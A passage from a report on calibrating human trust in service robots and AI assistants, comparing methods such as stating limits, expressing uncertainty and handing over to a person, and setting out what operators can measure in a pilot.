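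Robots can also ask for help. Terashima and colleagues describe KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues in which a robot lists the actions that might be correct and asks a person if more than one remains. But a robot that mishears an order with high confidence will not ask. Questions can also interrupt people, who gave lower usability ratings to robots that interrupted them. In a separate experiment on computer tasks, people were slower, more anxious and more likely to make mistakes when interrupted in the middle of a task than at a natural break.

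Lee and colleagues identified safety, privacy and complexity as risks that should change how a robot deals with a problem. An operator could also use these risks to decide which requests the robot should always pass to a person, such as questions about combining medicines.

### Evidence from robots and assistants

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from assistants. Apologies and other forms of trust repair do not belong in the table, because they can raise trust whether or not the machine deserves it.

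| Method | Tested on robots | Tested on assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Stating abilities and limits | Holbrook and colleagues, but every player got the warning | Bo and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Less humanlike form or wording | Holbrook and colleagues | Crolic and colleagues; Yazan and colleagues |
| Expressing uncertainty | KnowNo, as a way to ask for help | Kim, Liao and colleagues; Villavicencio and colleagues |
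| Showing sources | No experiment found | Kim, Vaughan and colleagues |
| Answering first | Holbrook and colleagues, without a comparison group | Mixed results in *AI Watchdog*'s review |
| Correction by the user | Terashima and colleagues | Elangovan and colleagues, as a response to warnings |
| Handover to a person | KnowNo, without a measure of customers' reliance | Klarna, without published error rates |

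Some methods should work for both robots and assistants. A shop robot could point to the sign that confirms its directions, much as an assistant can link to a source. Other methods depend on the kind of error. A correction button will probably always work better for a robot's visible mistakes than for an assistant's fluently worded ones.

### What to measure in a pilot

An operator can apply the two-by-two test to its own robot. Staff would grade a random sample of outputs as right or wrong, then record whether each customer acted on them. If the robot is right 80 percent of the time, staff would need to grade about 500 outputs to find 100 wrong ones, which is enough to estimate how often customers act on wrong outputs to within about 10 percentage points.

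*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) used chat records to sort students' attempts at quiz questions by whether ChatGPT's suggestion was right and whether the student followed it. In 46 of roughly 315 attempts, students ignored a correct suggestion and gave a wrong answer, while in 13 they followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. An assistant that is usually right gives users more good suggestions to ignore, so these counts don't show that students were more prone to ignore good suggestions than to follow bad ones. Operators should therefore report what share of right outputs users accept and, separately, what share of wrong outputs they accept.

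Staff can also use the graded sample to find out how many errors customers missed. They can compare the wrong outputs with complaints, corrections and requests for a person, then contact some of the customers who did not react. Some will have noticed the error and said nothing, while others will still believe the answer and need the right one.

Staff time should include charging, restarts, handovers and correcting mistakes. But it leaves out errors that customers don't notice, so it can fall when customers catch fewer mistakes. Suppose a machine gives 20 customers a wrong answer each, and staff take three minutes to correct each one that a customer notices. If customers notice 12, staff spend 36 minutes on corrections. If customers notice only four, staff spend 12 minutes, but 16 customers leave with a wrong answer.

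Operators should count repeat use separately from first visits and run the pilot long enough for curiosity to fade. Tests of warnings also have to last long enough for the novelty to fade. If customers accept fewer wrong answers in the first week but by the sixth accept as many as they did before the warning was added, they have probably stopped reading it.
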